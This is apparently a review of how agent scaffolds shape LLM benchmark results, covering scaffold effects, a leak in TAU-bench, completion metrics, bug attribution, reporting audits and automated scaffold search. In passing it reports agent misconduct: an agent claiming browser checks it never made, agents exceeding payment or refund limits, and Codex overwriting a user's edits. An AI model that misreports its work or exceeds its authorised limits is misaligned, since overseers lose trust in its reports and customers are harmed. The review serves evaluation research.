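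Agents that checked their work succeeded more often. On AssistantBench, the success rate was 77% with a check and 55% without. The corresponding rates were 50% and 27% on SciCode, and 30% and 27% on CORE-Bench. These rates are not adjusted for the model or the task. Stronger models may check more often, and easier tasks leave more time for checking.

The SciCode rule adds another problem, because it counts a run as checked only if the agent wrote a test and its code passed. Code that passes a test is more likely to be right, even if writing the test did nothing to improve it. Telling some agents to check their work and others not to, on the same tasks, would show whether checking helps.

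### The leak in TAU-bench

HAL's developers dropped their TAU-bench comparison because a scaffold from the benchmark's official code repository included test examples among the worked examples it put in the model's prompt. They found the leak only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded all the scaffold's results.

The scores alone would not have revealed the problem. If the leaked items raised pass rates, the scaffold would have looked good, and researchers who tested each model with each scaffold would have attributed the gain to the scaffold. A large scaffold effect is therefore a reason to read the prompts as well as the scores.

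The discarded runs still contained useful evidence of mistakes. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Another, running Gemini 2.0 Flash, refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the instructions allowed $100. A pass rate counts these failures the same as a booking the agent never attempted, though they would cost an airline or its customer far more.

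### Valid completion and Model-Harness Fit

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues analysed 52,168 logs from 111 settings, each a combination of model, scaffold and benchmark condition. They measured separately whether the agent solved the task and whether the run ended properly.

They call a run clean if it ended normally and delivered output the scorer could process. The valid completion rate is the share of all planned attempts that were clean. On their coding tasks, a clean run has to deliver a patch that can be applied to the code, whether or not it fixes the bug.

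Model-Harness Fit combines the two measures. For model m in scaffold h on benchmark b, let J(m, h, b) be the average score over all attempts, with every attempt that was not clean counted as zero. Fit compares this with J*(m, b), the best result that the same model achieved in any of the scaffolds tested, and averages over the benchmarks:

Fit(m, h) = 100 × average over b of [J(m, h, b) / J*(m, b)].

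Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at coding tasks. It ends 80 of them cleanly and solves the task in 30 of those. It also solves five tasks in runs that crashed. Its pass rate is 35% and its valid completion rate is 80%, but its J, which counts only attempts that end cleanly and solve the task, is 30%. If the same model reaches a J of 40% in its best scaffold for coding, the agent's scaffold gets 30/40, or 75%, for coding. If the agent's scaffold is the model's best on a second benchmark, it gets 100% there, and its Fit is the average of the two, 87.5.

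Fit can be used to compare scaffolds for a single model, but not to compare different models. Qwen3.6 in Codex has a higher Fit than MiniMax M3 in OpenCode (91 versus 87), yet it solved 27% of the 45 coding tasks while MiniMax solved 63%.

DeepSeek V4 Flash usually ended its runs cleanly in all four scaffolds, with an average valid completion rate of 91.3% to 94.0% over four benchmarks. On LOCA-Bench, which has long inputs, its rate never fell below 95%, while Kimi K2.7's ranged from 16% to 98%.

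This consistency did not extend to solving the tasks. DeepSeek's success rate on LOCA-Bench was 21% in DeepAgents and 51% in Codex. On the coding tasks, it ended 98% of its runs cleanly but solved no more than 36% of the tasks in any scaffold.

OpenCode led the other scaffolds in the comparison of three models because of its Fit, which was nearly the same for all three. The requirement that runs end cleanly contributed little to this lead. OpenCode's overall score was 87.5 (95% interval 84 to 90) when Zhang and colleagues counted only clean runs, and 87.8 when they counted every success, however the run ended. The four scaffolds ranked in the same order under both counts.

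Counting only clean runs matters more in some individual comparisons. MiniMax solved slightly more coding tasks in DeepAgents than in Codex (31.1% against 30.6%), but under that rule DeepAgents dropped to 25.6% and Codex stayed at 30.6%.

### Clean runs that fail and broken runs that succeed

Kimi K2.7's results on ClawMark, a set of 100 workplace tasks that unfold over several simulated days, show that a clean ending can be weak evidence of success. The model made 400 attempts with each scaffold, scored from 0 to 100 with partial credit.

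| | Clean runs | Mean score | Runs where a planned action went missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 12.0 | 6.8% |
| Pi | 99.3% | 11.9 | 40.5% |
| OpenCode | 88.0% | 70.4 | 0% |
| DeepAgents | 53.3% | 58.7 | 0% |

The last column comes from a search of the logs for responses in which Kimi said in its reasoning that it would act but produced neither a tool call nor visible text. Almost all of these were the last response in the run. The scaffold could then end the run normally even though the agent had not finished the work.

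Actions were missing from some of Kimi's runs in Codex and Pi, where it scored low, but from none in the two scaffolds where it did well. Within Codex and within Pi, however, the runs with missing actions scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so most of the 58-point gap between Codex and OpenCode must have another cause.

An agent can also earn credit in a run that ends abnormally, because many scorers examine the final state of the environment. If a coding agent repairs a bug and then crashes, the repaired file is still there. This happened in 25 runs on the coding tasks. With DeepAgents, Kimi earned nearly a third of its ClawMark score in runs that did not end cleanly.

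MiniMax had a different problem in Codex on AgentSkillOS, where agents have to produce files such as documents. It averaged only 36 out of 100, but about 95 in its clean runs, which were just over a third of the total. A run there is clean only if the agent leaves a new file in an expected location, so the average may be low more because MiniMax failed to deliver files than because its work was poor. However, the clean runs may cover different tasks from the others, so MiniMax would not necessarily have scored 95 on the rest.

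### Whether a log can show who is to blame

Some bugs occur only when a model behaves in a particular way and the scaffold handles that behaviour badly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 255 of them in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They found these bugs among 3,037 bug reports that had substantial discussion, drawn from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI.

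In one case, a user connected Google's Flan-T5 model to a LangChain agent. The agent's parser expected labels such as "Thought" and "Action", but the model replied in ordinary conversation, and the program crashed. Either a model that used the labels or a more tolerant parser would have avoided the crash. The log records the mismatch but cannot show whether the model or the parser should change.

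In another case, the model wrote a commit message (a description of a code change) with some words in backticks, which is normal in technical writing. Gemini CLI passed the message to the command shell, which treats text in backticks as a command, and those words disappeared from the message. This failure is easier to attribute to the scaffold, because the model's text was valid.

The same behaviour can also look different in different scaffolds. When a model gave a tool an unexpected argument, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports. Gemini CLI most often let the model try again, which led to endless retries in 13 of 29 reports, and CrewAI displayed a raw error message in 5 of 7. Counting crashes would therefore make this problem appear mostly in LangChain, even if models made the mistake equally often in every scaffold.

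In 108 of the 255 reports, nothing visibly went wrong. In one report, the agent in Codex described checks made in a browser's developer tools, but it had no access to those tools and the log contained no such calls. In another, Codex had shortened a long history and left out the edits the agent had already made, so the agent drew up a new plan as if it had just started. A judge that read only the last part of that log might blame the model for forgetting information that the scaffold had removed.

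People who know the software well sometimes disagree about whether to fix the scaffold or the model. In 168 of the reports, users proposed a change to the scaffold or complained about it, while developers merged a scaffold fix in 62 and attributed the problem to the model in 39. In one dispute, Codex had overwritten a user's changes to a file. The user suggested that the scaffold check the file's version before each edit, and an OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the model had to improve. Only 19 reports contained a direct conflict like this. More often, the developers took no clear position.

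Chen and colleagues selected reports with enough discussion to analyse, so their counts do not measure how common such failures are in benchmark runs. The reports do include some cases where a rubric with only two options, model or scaffold, would force an arbitrary choice.

A stronger test is to change the suspected cause and rerun the agent. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, which makes the log-reading tool HAL used, found that a cybersecurity test lacked some Python packages. Installing them raised performance by 10%. Liu and Han raised the output limit that had ended runs in OpenCode, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

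Even a fault that clearly stopped one step may not be why the run failed, since the agent might have failed later anyway. HAL's developers say that to find out, they would have to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and continue from there. They could not afford this, so their percentages describe what happened in failed runs, not how many of those runs would have succeeded if the error had been corrected.

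### One rubric for different kinds of agent

HAL's developers used the same six categories for all their benchmarks: violated instructions, tool errors, environment faults, verification, self-correction and cheating. But they had to write different rules for each benchmark, as these examples show.

| | Web research (AssistantBench) | Running research code (CORE-Bench) | Customer service (TAU-bench) |
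|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirms key results with a second source | Produces the required files before writing the report | Asks a question that obtains necessary information |
| Violated instruction | Claims success without evidence for the answer | Uses the wrong field names or data types in the report | Chooses the right tool but gives it a wrong argument |
| Environment fault | The browser or scaffold crashes before an answer | A software dependency blocks all progress | The simulated customer departs from the script |

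These rules are sensible for each kind of work, but the rates they produce aren't comparable, because asking a customer for a booking number is different from confirming a fact in a second source. If web agents verify their work in 60% of runs and customer-service agents do so in 40%, the difference may come entirely from the rules.

The valid completion rate is easier to apply across benchmarks, because every run either ends properly or does not. Zhang and colleagues still needed a separate definition for each benchmark: a patch that can be applied for coding, a file in the right place for document work, and a normal stop with a usable score for simulated customer service. Some of these definitions are stricter than others. Every agent ended at least 98% of its customer-service runs properly, while the rate on the coding tasks fell as low as 26%.

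None of these studies tested one unchanged rubric on coding, web and customer-service agents. The same categories can guide how to read the logs of all three, but each benchmark needs its own rules and human check. For example, HAL's rule for violated instructions had 87% precision on AssistantBench, but that figure can't be assumed to hold for the rule of the same name on CORE-Bench, which HAL's developers did not check by hand.

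## Audits of what agent evaluations report, and how evaluators choose a scaffold

Most people who read a score never see the logs behind it. They can interpret the score only if the paper or announcement reporting it describes the scaffold, the settings and the tasks. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked how often such details are available. They were prompted by two reports of SWE-bench Verified results for the same model that differed by about ten points. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the benchmark's maintainers had since relabelled the official scaffold. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which number to cite.

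### Twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight for agents and four for bare models. They checked whether each paper or its code repository disclosed five kinds of information, giving 1 point for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A paper's score is the average of its points for the kinds of information that apply to it.

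| | Eight agent papers | Four bare-model papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the tokens, money or time used to run the models. Seven got half marks for the scaffold, usually because they described it but did not identify the exact container. Many projects refer to a container by a tag such as "latest", which the maintainers can later attach to different software. Using a digest instead, a code computed from the container's contents, avoids this problem. The eighth paper, *SWE-bench*, got zero, though "not applicable" would also have been reasonable because it tested models without an agent loop.

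The scaffold field slightly raises the agent papers' average, which is 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it. Some of the gap between the agent and bare-model averages comes from uneven scoring of cost. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, got full marks for reporting the computing used in training, while *SWE-bench* got none for reporting the same kind of figure. Applying the stricter rule to both would lower the bare-model average from 0.66 to 0.59.

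One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and scored two of the agent papers from only their abstracts and code repositories. The sample also may not reflect current practice, because papers that introduce a benchmark are mostly older than the agents people now compare, and later teams may describe their scaffolds better. The audit does show that the standard references for these benchmarks are poor examples of reporting.

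### Eighteen thousand evaluation papers

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined far more papers in less depth. They used a DeepSeek model to find 18,574 papers, nearly all from 2022 to April 2026, that tested a named language model on applied work such as medicine, law, coding or education. They also used the DeepSeek model to extract details from every abstract and from the full text of the 4,766 papers they could obtain in readable form. Few of these papers concern agents, but doctors and officials may rely on them to judge what AI can do.

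For each paper, the audit measures the gap between the best model tested and the best model publicly available at the time of the test. It compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. If the best model a team tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) when the best public model was Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), the gap would be 7.9 points.

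The median gap was 10.45 points, but this figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18% of the full-text papers state when the test took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication for the rest. Assuming no delay gives a median of 14.84 points, and assuming a year gives 3.83. The median was 3.52 in the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable index value, but these papers may not be typical, because medical papers state the date much more often than coding papers do (28% against 5%). The literature does lag behind the best models, but possibly by much less than 10.45 points.

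The findings on disclosure don't depend on the dates. In the full texts, 72% of papers described how they prompted the model. Only 21% of papers testing a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and 5.6% of papers testing a model that could use tools reported whether it had access to any. All applicable settings were given in 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%. Some researchers who typed exam questions into a chat window may not have thought to mention that the model had no tools. But about half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, and readers of those conclusions need to know that the model had no tools.

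### The elicitation gap

A model tested without tools or with a poor scaffold may score well below what it could achieve, a difference called the elicitation gap. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold with a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and allowed up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

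Not all of those 29 points represent ability an ordinary user could use. The best scaffolds often use more computation on each task, for example by generating several answers and choosing one. They may also build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and writing tests. Such a scaffold might help much less on other work.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, from 2024. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold and 87% in the best ones. Simple scaffolds did much better than the predicted 54%. Guo and colleagues list 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast left out the gains from letting models reason for longer before they answer.

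Scaffolds still differ widely on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when they run a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists pass rates for ten scaffolds, ranging from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in ForgeCode. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce ForgeCode's result from its public code. Without it, the highest rate is 76.4% and the gap shrinks from 24 points to 18. A typical pair would differ by less, because these are the best and worst of ten scaffolds, some of which their developers tuned for this benchmark.

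A pass rate is therefore best treated as a lower limit on what the model can do. If an agent solves 58% of the tasks, its model can solve about that many, provided the agent did not find the answers somewhere. Its failures are weaker evidence about the model, because the model might solve some of those tasks with a different scaffold. This difference matters most in safety testing, where an evaluator may want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous.

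Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's finding that, on some agent tasks, better elicitation changed results much more than using a newer version of the model did. METR chooses scaffolds on separate tasks to avoid fitting them to the test, but a scaffold it never tried might still perform better.

### A common, native or tuned scaffold

In December 2025, Epoch AI recommended mini-SWE-agent as a common scaffold for comparing models. It had found that the choice of scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Other teams can inspect a small scaffold in full and run it again later. But a common scaffold may keep some models much further below their best possible performance than others, as R2E-Gym did with Devstral-2.

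Results also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, through different hosting companies. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so GPT-OSS-120B performed the same at all three effort levels. Other hosts cut off answers or returned errors, especially with newer models. For open models, Epoch AI considers the host the largest source of variation in results.

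A developer's native scaffold is the natural choice for measuring what customers get, but a test that runs each model in a different product can't rank the models themselves. The native scaffold also isn't always the strongest. Claude Code came last among the scaffolds tested with Opus 4.6, and METR found that neither Claude Code nor Codex had a significant advantage over METR's own scaffolds.

Tuning a scaffold for each model should come closest to the limit of what the model can do, which makes it the best choice for testing whether a model could be dangerous. It is a poor basis for ranking models, because it is hard to ensure that each is tuned equally well. Epoch AI also warns that evaluators who customise scaffolds may overfit them to the benchmark.

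AI companies do this kind of tuning for their own announcements. Guo and colleagues found that developers' reported scores on SWE-bench Verified were 2 to 4 points above the best open-source results for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. They attribute the difference to prompts, extra computing and selection among several candidate answers, but outsiders cannot confirm that explanation without access to the companies' scaffolds. The scores may also cover different tasks. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure problems, which left out 4.6% of the benchmark.

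### Automated search for better scaffolds

Tuning a scaffold used to require engineers to read failed runs and rewrite it by hand. Meta-Harness gives this job to a coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The agent can read the code, scores and logs of every scaffold tried so far. It works out why earlier scaffolds failed and writes new ones, which the system tests and adds to the collection. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

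On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the scaffold this search produced, compared with 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, the best scaffold the search started from. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the search reached 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best existing scaffold. Each lead is at most two tasks out of 89, and Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score. They explain that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that other teams also tune on it repeatedly.

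Searching for a scaffold and scoring it on the same tasks can inflate the result in two ways. First, the top score is partly luck. If 60 scaffolds are equally good and each one's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Running the winner again would remove this error. Second, the search favours designs that happen to suit those particular tasks, and running the winner again would not correct for that. Lee and colleagues searched the new scaffolds' code for text copied from the tasks, which can catch a stored answer but not a general design that works unusually well on these 89 problems.

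Their mathematics experiment is more convincing because it tested the scaffold on problems that weren't used to choose it. They used 250 problems and GPT-OSS-20B to search for a way to retrieve useful worked examples, then tested the chosen scaffold on 200 new problems with that model and four others. All five models did better than they did without retrieval, by 4.7 points on average, but the gain over ordinary word-matching retrieval was only 1.3 points.

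*Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) compares two search methods on five benchmarks. On every benchmark, the pass rate was lower on new tasks than on tasks used in the search. The new tasks may have been harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. The results after switching to another model are a stronger reason for caution. At its highest effort setting, the replacement model scored 11 points lower in one optimised scaffold than in the scaffold the search had started from. Another scaffold included all the agent's notes in every input. This worked for the original model, which wrote little, but with the wordier replacement the scaffold returned nothing on 65 to 99 of 372 tasks, depending on the effort setting.

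Some scaffolds found by search do transfer to other models. Agentic Harness Engineering, which starts from a scaffold with only a shell, raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports that the resulting scaffold also helped models from other families. Tested separately, long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools 3.3, and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) 2.2, while the rewritten general instructions lowered the score by 2.3 points.

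### What a search shows about a model's limit

Searching for a better scaffold leaves the model unchanged, so each improvement shows that an earlier score understated what the model could do. Such improvements are now cheap to find. In *AGL-SKILL* (2026), ordinary coding agents with budgets of $5 or $25 improved agents running GPT-5.4 mini and beat the strongest published search method on unseen tasks in every benchmark. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 added only 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an evaluator tries only one scaffold and concludes that a model can't do a task, a search costing a few dollars could show that the conclusion is wrong.

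A better scaffold may not replace a stronger model. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares optimised scaffolds with the original scaffold running either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning. On average, the optimised scaffolds came close to these stronger agents or beat them on HotpotQA and AppWorld, but they did not beat them on the hardest tasks. Much of the gain on these two benchmarks may have come from solving easier tasks more reliably.

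Weaker models may gain the most from a better scaffold. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that automated search improved 14 of 15 pairings of model and benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, gained 44 points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11. In these figures, a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. Epoch AI also found that scaffolds matter more for weaker models, but the GAIA experiment and *Harness-Bench* gave mixed results.

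Search also uses computing that an evaluator could use in other ways. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) found that an evolved scaffold beat a fixed one when both cost the same to run. But that comparison leaves out the cost of the search, and the paper did not test whether spending the same money on extra attempts would have worked as well.

### Testing models on their ability to improve scaffolds

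Some benchmarks now test how well models design scaffolds. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same simple scaffold, which had only a shell and a way to submit answers, and had each model improve it for a fixed second model. Each of the nine could test its changes on 160 tasks, and the researchers then scored its final scaffold on 448 others. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had already introduced a set of tasks for agents that improve other agents, although Huang and colleagues call *Evo-Bench* the first benchmark of its kind.

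| | Search | Office work | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Improved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Improved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Improved by Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Made by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol improved the starting scaffold the most, by 16.6 points overall, and its scaffold almost matched the human-made one. About 13 of those points came from the search tasks, where the starting scaffold did very badly. Scores on office work hardly improved. On the general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold beat the human-made one by only two tasks out of 64. Models also tended to make their best changes early and then make harmful ones in later rounds.

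The choice of tasks makes these gains larger than they would be on ordinary work. Huang and colleagues ran twelve scaffolds on 2,329 candidate tasks and favoured those on which better scaffolds reliably scored higher. This suits their purpose, since a task can't test scaffold design if the scaffold doesn't affect the score. But it may also favour certain models, because the twelve scaffolds came from searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first three took the top three places in the final ranking. They may be the best at designing scaffolds, but the selection could have favoured tasks suited to their style of scaffold.

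### The Harness Card

As scaffolds become easier to change, naming the model and the benchmark describes less of a test. Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card, which describes the scaffold in seven layers. The evidence that these layers affect results is stronger for some than for others.

| Layer | What the card asks for | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
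| Execution | Sandbox, network access, step and time limits | An output limit ended 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's runs in OpenCode, and 33 of them failed |
| Tools | Tool list, call format, error messages | GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0% to 100% on one set of tasks with structured tool calls |
| Context | Input limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | Restoring missing answer options recovered 60% of a loss in safety scores |
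| Scheduling | Agent loop, retries, delegation, stopping rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 26 points lower in one planning loop than in another with the same tools |
| Verification | Output parser, self-checks, tests | A reviewer cut rule violations in a simulated bank from 9.6% to 6.4% |
| Observability | Logs, saved states | Little direct effect on scores, but logs exposed the leak in TAU-bench |
| Governance | Permissions, human approval | Zhang and colleagues changed it only along with many other parts |

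The first four layers have the strongest support, because changing them produced large differences in experiments that kept the model fixed. Most of these effects occurred with particular models, so readers can use the card to identify what might explain a gap, but not to predict how large the effect should be.

Zhang and colleagues also read the logs from their own runs of three models, each tested with three scaffolds. They attribute the first improvement mainly to clearer tool formats and shorter histories, which reduced malformed outputs and repeated searches. They attribute the second mainly to checks that caught failed edits and useless test commands before the agent submitted its work. These explanations are plausible, but they give no counts, and each step changed many parts of the scaffold at once.

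The card omits some details that could matter just as much. It has no entry for the wording of the scaffold's instructions, although stricter wording alone changed accuracy on the BBQ bias test by 1 to 23 points. It also has no entry for the limit on the length of each model output, and the sample card for the full scaffold leaves out the 4,096-token limit that may have lowered every score in the grid.

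Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit form fills both gaps. It also records the scaffold's version, the container's digest, the date, the number of attempts and the cost. To reduce the work, they wrote additions of about 30 lines that make two existing agent programs save this information automatically after each run. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a broader checklist of 13 items for any paper that tests a language model. Its core items include the exact model version and the use of reasoning.

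Neither the card nor the audit form covers how many versions of a scaffold its developers tried, or which tasks they tried them on. Without that information, a reader could not tell that Meta-Harness's Terminal-Bench score comes from the same tasks used in its search, while its mathematics score comes from new ones.
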